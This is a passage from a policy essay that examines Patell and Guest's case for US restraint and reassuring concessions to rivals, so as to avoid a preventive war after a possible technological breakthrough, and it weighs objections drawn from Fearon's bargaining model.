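Promises that seem adequate while a rival is unsure whether the United States will gain an advantage might suddenly fall short if a breakthrough made that advantage look certain. The United States would then have little time to make stronger ones.

### Does restraint concede too much?

Patell and Guest argue that concessions to reassure adversaries are meant to protect the United States from a preventive war, which would be extremely damaging even if the United States won. Some Americans will object to making such concessions, but a country that doesn't intend to destroy its rivals loses little by giving up the ability to do so. Patell and Guest add that during the Cold War, the United States sometimes designed its nuclear forces for stability rather than for the best chance of winning a war.

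This answers the general objection well, but some of the measures would carry serious risks for a peaceful country. Chips held abroad could fall into hostile hands, and locked weapons might fail to defend an ally. Rivals could also use the threat of war to demand further commitments. Patell and Guest acknowledge this danger and leave open how to limit the commitments to reasonable ones, such as respect for sovereignty.

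Rivals may object that the promise covers too little, since it rules out threats to a country's survival but not hard bargaining over trade, territory or influence. A weapon that can't strike first, or a switch that responds only to an attack, could calm a government that fears destruction. But in Fearon's original model, the declining state fears the terms it would have to accept once it is weaker, so neither measure would help it. Reassuring such a state would also require limits on how far power shifts, or benefits that the leading state couldn't take back.
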